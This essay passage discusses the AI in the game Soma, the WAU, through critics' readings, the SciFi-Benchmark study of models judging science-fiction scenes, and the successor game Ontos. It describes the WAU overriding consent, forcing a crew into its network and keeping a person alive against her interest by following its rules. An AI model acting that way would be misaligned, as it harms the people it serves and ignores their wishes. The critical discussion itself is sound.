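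In one of several essays on the game in a 2024 issue of Bullet Points Monthly, Benfell interpreted the WAU as a metaphor for the evolutionary drive to survive. On this reading, the WAU wants roughly what Simon wants, and life in its network is one more way of living on, so there is no faulty instruction. Benfell took comfort in the thought that all matter decays and becomes part of something else, and she wasn't horrified by the WAU. Her reading explains why the WAU and the ARK seem so alike, but it doesn't address consent, even though Akers and the Proxies forced the crew of Theta into the network.

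Ed Smith, in *Ideologies Kinda Feller*, cared more about Simon and Catherine than about the game's ideas, which he called compelling but sophomoric. He remarked in a parenthesis that the gel keeps things alive whatever state they are in, "as if machines are able to understand life in binary terms only". That is a fair summary of the WAU's mistake, but he did not develop the point.

Smith came close to the subject again in a passage about city-building games. In *Cities: Skylines II*, quirks in the code filled players' cities with homeless people, and its makers and players treated this as a bug to fix. Like the WAU, the program had followed its rules to a result nobody wanted, but Smith used the example to criticise how games portray society. Reid McCarter, in *My Brain Is Bleeding*, wrote about the fear of dying alone and did not mention the WAU.

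A reader of Watts's essay made one of the few comparisons between the WAU and real technology. Replying to somebody who thought the WAU was humanity's better option, the reader argued that it could at most evolve new functions, and linked to an article on evolved antennas. The reader's point was that the station was falling apart and the WAU could not reverse this, however inventive it became. A computer program designs such antennas by generating many shapes, keeping those that score best and varying them again, so the comparison suits a WAU that works by trial and error.

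Several writers returned to the game for its tenth anniversary in September 2025. In The Nocturnal Rambler's *SOMA 10th anniversary retrospective* (2025), a blogger who remembered a thought-provoking story and rather weak gameplay replayed it to see whether it held up. In Way Too Many Games' *SOMA, a Ten Year Reunion* (2025), the reviewer played it because people had always recommended it as one of the best story-driven adventures. Neither piece makes an argument about AI. In The Punished Backlog's *Revisiting SOMA 10 years later*, the writer asks whether Simon's existence has value when the original Simon died so long ago, and still has no answer.

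A few months later, a GamesRadar+ writer summed Soma up as a "story of brain scans, consciousness, and identity" in *Ontos looks like it's channeling the spirit of the most upsetting horror game*. People were using AI systems every day by then, but the description could have been written when the game came out in 2015.

### Have AI researchers used the game?

There is no good evidence that Soma influenced work on AI safety. LessWrong, the discussion site associated with Yudkowsky, has a page on the paperclip maximiser but no known substantial discussion of Soma. The only traceable influence is that of the paperclip thought experiment on Frictional.

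This is not very surprising, because an example for a technical argument needs a clearly stated goal, and nobody knows what the WAU's instructions were. The WAU also takes longer to explain than the paperclips and the paralysed smiles, which Bostrom had already published by 2015. Each of those takes a few sentences, while a researcher explaining the WAU would have to describe a comet, a station and several dozen dead people.

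AI researchers have also used other fiction in their work. *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025) uses scenes from science fiction to study how AI models would behave in a robot's place. In one scene, WALL-E, the waste-compacting robot from the Pixar film, has been working alone on a deserted planet for centuries when he finds a green sprout in a boot and asks what to do. In another example, a machine considers converting all atoms, including those in people, into paperclips. The study tested Google's Gemini model with a "robot constitution", a set of written rules for behaviour.

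The WAU's decisions would make harder questions. WALL-E can protect the sprout without hurting anyone, and a model needs little wisdom to reject the paperclips. Amy Azzaro's injuries left the WAU with no harmless option. Anyone writing a useful question about her would have to specify whether she could be woken and asked what she wanted, how long help might take to arrive, and whether she would ever be able to move. A model's choice to keep her alive might be right or cruel depending on those details.

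### Ontos

Frictional has been working on a successor for most of the time since Soma. In 2017 the studio described a second project that would focus less on direct horror and more on helping the player understand "different concepts", and said it was building the fourth version of its HPL engine for this game. The project was probably *Ontos*, since GamingTrend's *Check out ONTOS from the creators of SOMA* names HPL4 as the engine, and Grip said when he announced the game that it had been in development for more than ten years.

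Kepler Interactive and Frictional Games announced Ontos in December 2025. Gematsu's *Kepler Interactive and Frictional Games announce sci-fi mystery thriller ONTOS* (2025) reports that Grip hoped the game would do for the nature of reality what Soma had done for consciousness. Grip's own Xbox Wire post, *Introducing Ontos* (2025), describes a converted hotel on the Moon where the player takes part in morally complex "Experiments".

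The hotel, Samsara, stands on the ruins of a failed mining colony, and its residents have split into philosophical factions. In GamesRadar+'s *Soma successor Ontos is "like Shadow of the Colossus"*, Grip described one encounter with a man trapped inside a computer made of rats. The computer offers to explain what is going on. The example suggests that Frictional is still more interested in what it would be like to exist inside such a machine than in how to control it. No statement by the studio from 2025 or 2026 about the safety of real AI systems has been found.

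Frictional first planned to release *Ontos* in 2026. Gematsu's *ONTOS delayed to 2027* (2026) reports that the studio delayed the game by a year because of its size and the depth of its story. A new gameplay trailer followed in September 2026, according to GameFreniacs' *ONTOS* (2026).

*Ontos* differs most clearly from Soma in what players can decide. Grip told GamesRadar+ that Soma's story depended on the game being quite linear, whereas *Ontos* players will be able to tackle things in different orders and in many ways. Multiplayer.it's *ONTOS, abbiamo provato il nuovo gioco degli autori di SOMA* (2026), based on about 20 minutes of play at the Gamescom trade fair, describes how seriously Frictional seemed to take the player's choices as the biggest surprise. By contrast, a Soma player can poison the machine that runs the whole station and see almost nothing change.
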